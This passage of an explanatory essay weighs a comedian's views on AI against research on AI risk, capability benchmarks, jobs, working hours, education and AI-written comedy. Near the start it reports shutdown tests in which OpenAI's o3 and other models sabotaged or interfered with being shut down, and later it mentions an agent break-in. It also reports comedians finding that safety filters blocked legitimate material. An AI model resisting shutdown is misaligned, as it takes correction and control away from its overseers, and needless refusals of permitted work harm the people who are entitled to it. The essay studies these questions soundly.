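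In 2025 the American group Palisade Research tested whether language models would allow a shutdown. It gave them simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow it, and far more often without those instructions. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, then found that the resistance vanished when they made it clear that shutdown took priority over the task. They suspected that the cause was confusion about conflicting instructions rather than a wish to survive. Palisade later found that some models still interfered despite an explicit ban, at rates that depended heavily on the wording.

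These results favour Russell's view that resistance can arise without an instinct. They also give LeCun some support, because a clear instruction often curbed that resistance.

### The Flemish debate

Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher of technology, takes a similar view to Scheire on whether AI could take over. In *Misvattingen over artificiële intelligentie*, published by the Belgian sceptics' organisation SKEPP, he calls the idea a misunderstanding. He says that people made AI and still control it, and that intelligence does not automatically bring power, jokingly citing the ministers of the Trump administration as evidence. His argument about power is less convincing for AI agents that people have already given power through passwords, money and control of other software.

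Coeckelbergh worries more about the people behind AI. He told Hulstaert (2026), in *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren*, that a few billionaires largely determine what the future looks like, and that AI threatens the foundations of democracy. Unlike Scheire's black swan, which is an accident that nobody intended, the danger Coeckelbergh describes is already visible and serves somebody's interests.

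Vincent Ginis, a professor at VUB, is more alarmed about control. Writing in *De Standaard* during the week of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he compared the summit to *Don't Look Up*, the film in which politicians ignore an approaching comet. He wrote that the summit was supposed to be about safety, but the participants were busy with publicity and power. He called the threat real and listed dangers including mass unemployment, disinformation and AI that makes decisions people can no longer understand or control. He also told VRT NWS that AI systems able to improve themselves would mark a new threshold in AI safety.

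Nieuwsblad (2024) asked Jan Rabaey, a Flemish engineer who spent his career at Berkeley, whether AI might exterminate humanity. He said that the possibility exists.

The sharpest attack on such warnings came from Walraven (2026) on the investigative news site Apache. In *Doomerism does not dominate the AI debate by coincidence*, he argues that they rest on little concrete evidence, make the technology look more powerful than it is and distract from the damage AI already does to the environment and climate. He was responding to events that autumn. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of such a disaster within ten years above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then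 called for slower development and cited the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

Walraven is right that estimates such as Hubinger's are personal judgements, not measurements. An AI company may also profit when people think its product is immensely powerful. That is a weaker reason to doubt someone who has just resigned, and no reason to doubt Russell's argument, which he made as an academic years before the current boom. The article's opening statement that AI scientists see no reason to fear superintelligence is wrong as a general claim, since Bengio and Russell are AI scientists who do. The environmental harm is a separate matter, because a government can limit the emissions of data centres and also require companies to contain their agents.

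Scheire shares Walraven's impatience with science-fiction images, but he sees the neglected danger more in future failures than in present pollution. He could therefore accept Ginis's concern about control more easily than Walraven could, if he came to see an agent that escapes its limits as one of the glitches he describes.

### What would settle the disagreement

Turner thought that both sides in the 2019 debate should instead have asked how probable it is that seeking power is the best plan for the objectives people are likely to give a machine, or that a machine will learn to seek power in training. He has since cautioned that a reward in training does not become the system's goal. It strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, so a real agent may never calculate its average score as Russell's coffee robot does. This weakens the claim that a machine is mathematically certain to resist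 being switched off, but an agent that often succeeds by getting round obstacles may still learn to treat an off switch as another obstacle.

Researchers can study this by interrupting agents halfway through many kinds of task and comparing cases where the interruption prevents success with cases where it makes no difference. If the agents resist only when it prevents success, the task is probably the cause. Scheire's calm about the off switch would be justified if clear instructions ended the resistance, even in more capable agents that do not suspect a test. Resistance that persisted or grew would be a reason for concern, even if nobody found anger or consciousness in the software.

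Real incidents also matter, because a laboratory test may miss what agents do in ordinary use. Before publishing its findings on the break-in, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wanted the researchers to establish the motives behind the behaviour and how training had produced them.

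Even with good measurements, people would still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Bengio suggested in 2019 that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If the remaining 0.1% meant the death of everyone alive, the expected toll would be about eight million deaths. Whether the benefits of AI justify that risk is a moral and political question, and Scheire did not say in the interview how he would answer it.

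## How far AI will go and what it will do to work

Scheire makes no firm prediction about how capable AI agents will become, which partly determines how much people should worry about them. When What's On asked him what the future looked like, he answered "Nobody knows!" He said the newest language models, such as GPT-5, weren't much better than the previous ones, so perhaps the period of rapid progress was over. But he said AGI might also be close, as some technology entrepreneurs believe.

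Scheire was sure that AI is not a fad, because even existing software has new abilities that won't disappear from workplaces any time soon. By April 2026 this was hardly controversial in Flanders. De Roo, Van Rompuy and colleagues (2026), in *Economische groei en een toekomstbestendige arbeidsmarkt met artificiële intelligentie*, told the Flemish Parliament that AI had long ceased to be a vision of the future. Scheire also thought that if more efficient methods free up computing power, it will almost certainly go into the race for AGI.

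The publicity for his show is older and more sceptical. ie-net repeated part of it in March 2024, and the Lichfield Garrick still used it to advertise the 2026 tour. It suggests that computers may never think and reason as people do. It also calls the dream of "Fully Automated Luxury Communism", the title of a 2019 book about machines providing plenty for everyone, "far from certain".

Scheire could believe both that a system might do every intellectual task and that it would not think as people do. A chess program, for example, wins without thinking like a grandmaster. AI's effect on jobs depends on whether its work is good enough and cheap enough.

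### After GPT-5

Others shared Scheire's disappointment with GPT-5. *Vibe coding through the GPT-5 mess*, an episode of The Vergecast podcast from the week of the launch, discussed why the model was a smaller leap than GPT-4 had been. A science blogger was more positive in *Chat-GPT 5 Is Out* (2025) and found the model "definitely better than the previous versions", though partly because it flattered him less.

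How large an advance GPT-5 represents depends on which earlier model it is compared with. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its estimate was about five minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, an hour and a half for o3, released in April 2025, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The increase from o3 to GPT-5 was only about 50%, but it took just four months. At that rate, the length of the tasks would more than triple in a year.

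AI kept improving after that. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of reasoning, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all of the puzzles, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

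In February, a month before the launch, Scheire had told Narkunaite that AI was "very far" from overtaking purely human tasks, but he didn't say which tasks he meant. If they included puzzles that people could solve and machines could not, AI closed most of the gap within nine months.

Ordinary office work has so far been harder for AI. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. However, two Claude models reached a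 contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

The year's developments showed that rapid progress was not over when Scheire wondered about it, but they did not settle whether AGI is near. Unlike solving a puzzle with a definite solution, writing a research report requires deciding what is worth saying and noticing when the first draft is poor. However, Epoch's tasks came from one specialised organisation, and many competent office workers would also fail to meet its standard. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 is also a reason not to assume that the remaining gap will last.

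His prediction about computing power looks sound so far. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development rather than on answering customers' questions. Cheaper computing also makes more experiments affordable, so greater efficiency may not reduce total spending. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the same effect in 1865, after more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

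### The weavers

Scheire called AI "the 'loom' of knowledge work". He told What's On that weaving machines took over manual labour, which increased efficiency and provoked massive protests, but that manual labour has clearly not disappeared. He then asked what happens when people automate brainwork.

The comparison holds up well for the economy as a whole. The economist James Bessen found that machines removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in the nineteenth-century United States, but the number of factory weavers grew. Cloth became so much cheaper that people bought far more of it. AI could have a similar effect on legal advice or software, which many people would buy more of if prices fell.

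Handloom weavers fared much worse. In *The History of Wages in the Cotton Trade* (1910), the statistician George Henry Wood put the earnings of British cotton handloom weavers at about 20 shillings a week in 1806, a little over eight in 1820 and about six in 1830. Prices also fell, but far less. The trade had around 240,000 handloom weavers at its peak in the 1820s and some 40,000 by 1850. A man who started weaving at 20 in 1806 was 44 by 1830, so his pay fell within his working life, and the survival of manual labour in general would not have comforted him much.

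The power loom was only partly to blame. Most of the fall in earnings had already happened by 1820, when Britain had only about 14,000 power looms. Spinning machines had made yarn cheap and drawn many new workers into weaving, which was quick to learn, and discharged soldiers joined them after the Napoleonic Wars. The power loom then kept earnings from recovering. So a technology can leave workers highly vulnerable before it replaces them, if it makes their trade easy to enter.

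Vincent Ginis, the VUB professor who is more alarmed than Scheire about control, uses the loom as a warning. A VUB article about his views cites Marguerite Yourcenar's *L'Œuvre au noir*, a novel set in the sixteenth century in which mechanical looms reduce home weavers to begging, while others take worse-paid work in the new workshops. The novel is not evidence about wages, but Wood's figures support the general picture.

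A difference between the two technologies also weakens Scheire's comparison. Levels and Schokker (2026), in *AI vraagt om herziening van expertiseontwikkeling*, point out that robots mainly replaced routine work by people with little schooling, while AI affects highly skilled knowledge workers and non-routine tasks. When machines took over physical work, many families eventually moved into jobs in offices, shops and schools. If AI becomes good at most office work, it is less clear what jobs people would move to next. They might move back towards manual work, such as care and repairs, unless robots learn to do that too.

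### Fewer jobs for beginners

In LSE's *Don’t Believe the Hype About AI Job Displacement* (2026), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh and the virtual-reality specialist Lauren Wong argue that AI isn't good enough to replace people at their jobs, and that even if it were, people could choose to develop it in ways that support workers. Both reassurances are common in this debate. Epoch's test is good evidence for the first, but an employer can hire fewer people without replacing anyone completely. If AI drafts the contracts that three trainees used to draft, one trainee may be enough to check them.

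The clearest signs of this are among young people. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied the records of millions of workers from ADP, an American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared employment in the most and least exposed ones. They also compared jobs within the same firm, so that a company's general troubles would not look like an effect of AI. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the others, while older workers in the same occupations had fared much better.

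A year later, the gap had widened. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the same three researchers found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Such a gap can open when firms stop filling junior posts, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs to AI. The researchers found no widespread displacement across the workforce.

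The Banque de France reports a similar pattern in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

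The Canadian result matters because AI's effect on jobs is hard to isolate from other changes in late 2022. ChatGPT appeared just as central banks were raising interest rates and technology companies were ending a hiring spree. Comparing jobs exposed to AI with unexposed ones only partly solves this problem, since software developers are both very exposed to AI and unusually dependent on low interest rates. AI probably caused part of the gap in the United States and France, but these studies can't establish exactly how much.

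The evidence so far supports Scheire's view that work survives automation, but it also shows who may be harmed by the change. A shortage of junior posts could also hurt employers. Today's experienced lawyers and programmers learned their trade partly by doing the simple work that AI now does, so firms that hire few beginners will be short of experts to promote in ten years.

### Who would get the day off

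Scheire's most hopeful idea about work is that if AI really creates huge gains in efficiency, "we could, for example, evolve toward a four-day work week." Much depends on who "we" are, which he didn't say.

Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in total, and AI lets them produce 25% more per hour. The firm now needs only 3,200 hours to produce the same amount. It could use the gain in at least three ways:

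| What the firm does | Staff | Hours each | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortens the week | 100 | 32 | unchanged |
| Cuts jobs | 80 | 40 | unchanged |
| Sells more | 100 | 40 | 25% higher |

The technology is the same in every row, and the row a firm ends up in depends on its owners, its customers, the bargaining power of its staff and the law.

The history of working hours is somewhat encouraging. KNAW's *The Feasibility of a Four-Day Workweek* (2025), a summary of an article to which the Dutch academy of sciences contributed expert comment, compares today's debate with the Dutch move from six working days to five in the 1960s. Automation made that change affordable, and without similar productivity gains a four-day week looks doubtful. But productivity gains alone have often not been enough to shorten working hours. British textile workers had to campaign for decades before Parliament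 limited women and teenagers in the mills to ten hours a day in 1847. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that his grandchildren's generation would be several times richer and work about 15 hours a week. They did become that much richer, but they worked much longer hours than he predicted.

Belgium already allows a four-day week, but without shorter hours. Under a 2022 labour reform, private-sector employees may, if their employer agrees, work their full-time hours in four longer days for renewable periods of up to six months, as UGent @ Work's *Hoe kijken Vlaamse werknemers naar de vierdaagse werkweek?* (2022) explains. Someone on a 38-hour contract works four days of nine and a half hours, so this is not the reward for efficiency that Scheire has in mind.

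A British trial in 2022 came closer. Sixty-one organisations with about 2,900 workers cut hours for six months without cutting pay, and 56 of them continued afterwards. The trial began before ChatGPT was widely known in offices, which suggests that some firms could already shorten the week. But the organisations had volunteered, so they were probably the ones that could cut hours most easily.

### Students and trust

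Students will soon be competing for junior posts, and Scheire thinks probably all of them work with language models, as he told Gilroy in *Science meets comedy* before his Bristol date in March 2026. This was only a slight exaggeration, since 92% of British undergraduates in a 2025 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute said they used AI in some form.

Scheire added that the job market was "either in the middle or past the big AI revolution", and that knowing how AI works is therefore a big advantage. The suggestion that the revolution may be past already looks premature. Learning how AI works is reasonable advice, but it helps applicants compete for junior jobs without creating more of them.

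He also said that a basic understanding gives people a much better feel for when to trust AI. *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, a study by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues, gives a reason for caution. In it, 246 people solved 20 logic problems from an American law-school admission test with ChatGPT's help. They did better than people usually do without it, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. The study did not test a course or a show like Scheire's, and a lesson focused on typical mistakes might work better than general knowledge.

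How students use AI also matters. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Pupils with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help largely avoided this drop in scores. According to VUB, its researcher Tim Brys wants universities to slow down and return to exams on paper. Such exams would at least show what students can do alone.

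Scheire took no position on exams in either interview. His general advice, in *Lieven GOES UK*'s description of his book, is to get to know AI "and then decide whether, and how, you want to use it". A school or an employer may make that choice for a pupil or a junior employee.

The research is also hard to keep up with. De Bruyckere (2026), in *De problemen met al dat onderzoek naar AI en onderwijs*, writes that he no longer knows which new studies are worth discussing on his education blog. A Stanford collection of research on AI in schools held 818 papers in October 2025 and more than 1,100 a few months later.

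### Can AI write the jokes?

When What's On asked about the creative professions, Scheire answered with the example of the loom and did not say whether AI would replace comedians. His stage show does include a comic piece written by AI, the platypus's break-up letter. Part of the joke is that a machine wrote it, so the letter shows little about whether AI could write a comedian's act.

Piotr Mirowski and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 20 professional comedians who used AI in their work about writing comedy with language models, most of them at the Edinburgh Fringe in August 2023. Many found the models useful for a first draft or a structure but thought the jokes were bland. One compared the results to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". The comedians also complained that safety filters blocked material about sex, violence and minorities, including jokes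 by people from those minorities about their own lives.

Amateur joke writers are easier to match than professionals. In 2024 Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz asked ordinary people and ChatGPT to write short jokes to the same prompts, and other people rated the jokes without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT outscored most of the human writers, by margins that varied with the task. In a second test, readers found its satirical headlines about as funny as real ones from The Onion, whose writers are professionals.

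Both studies used models that are several generations old, so today's may well be funnier. They also tested writing rather than performance. Scheire told What's On that a stand-up has nowhere to hide, because "either the crowd laughs or it doesn't". A comedian who buys or generates a good joke still has to get the crowd to laugh at it.
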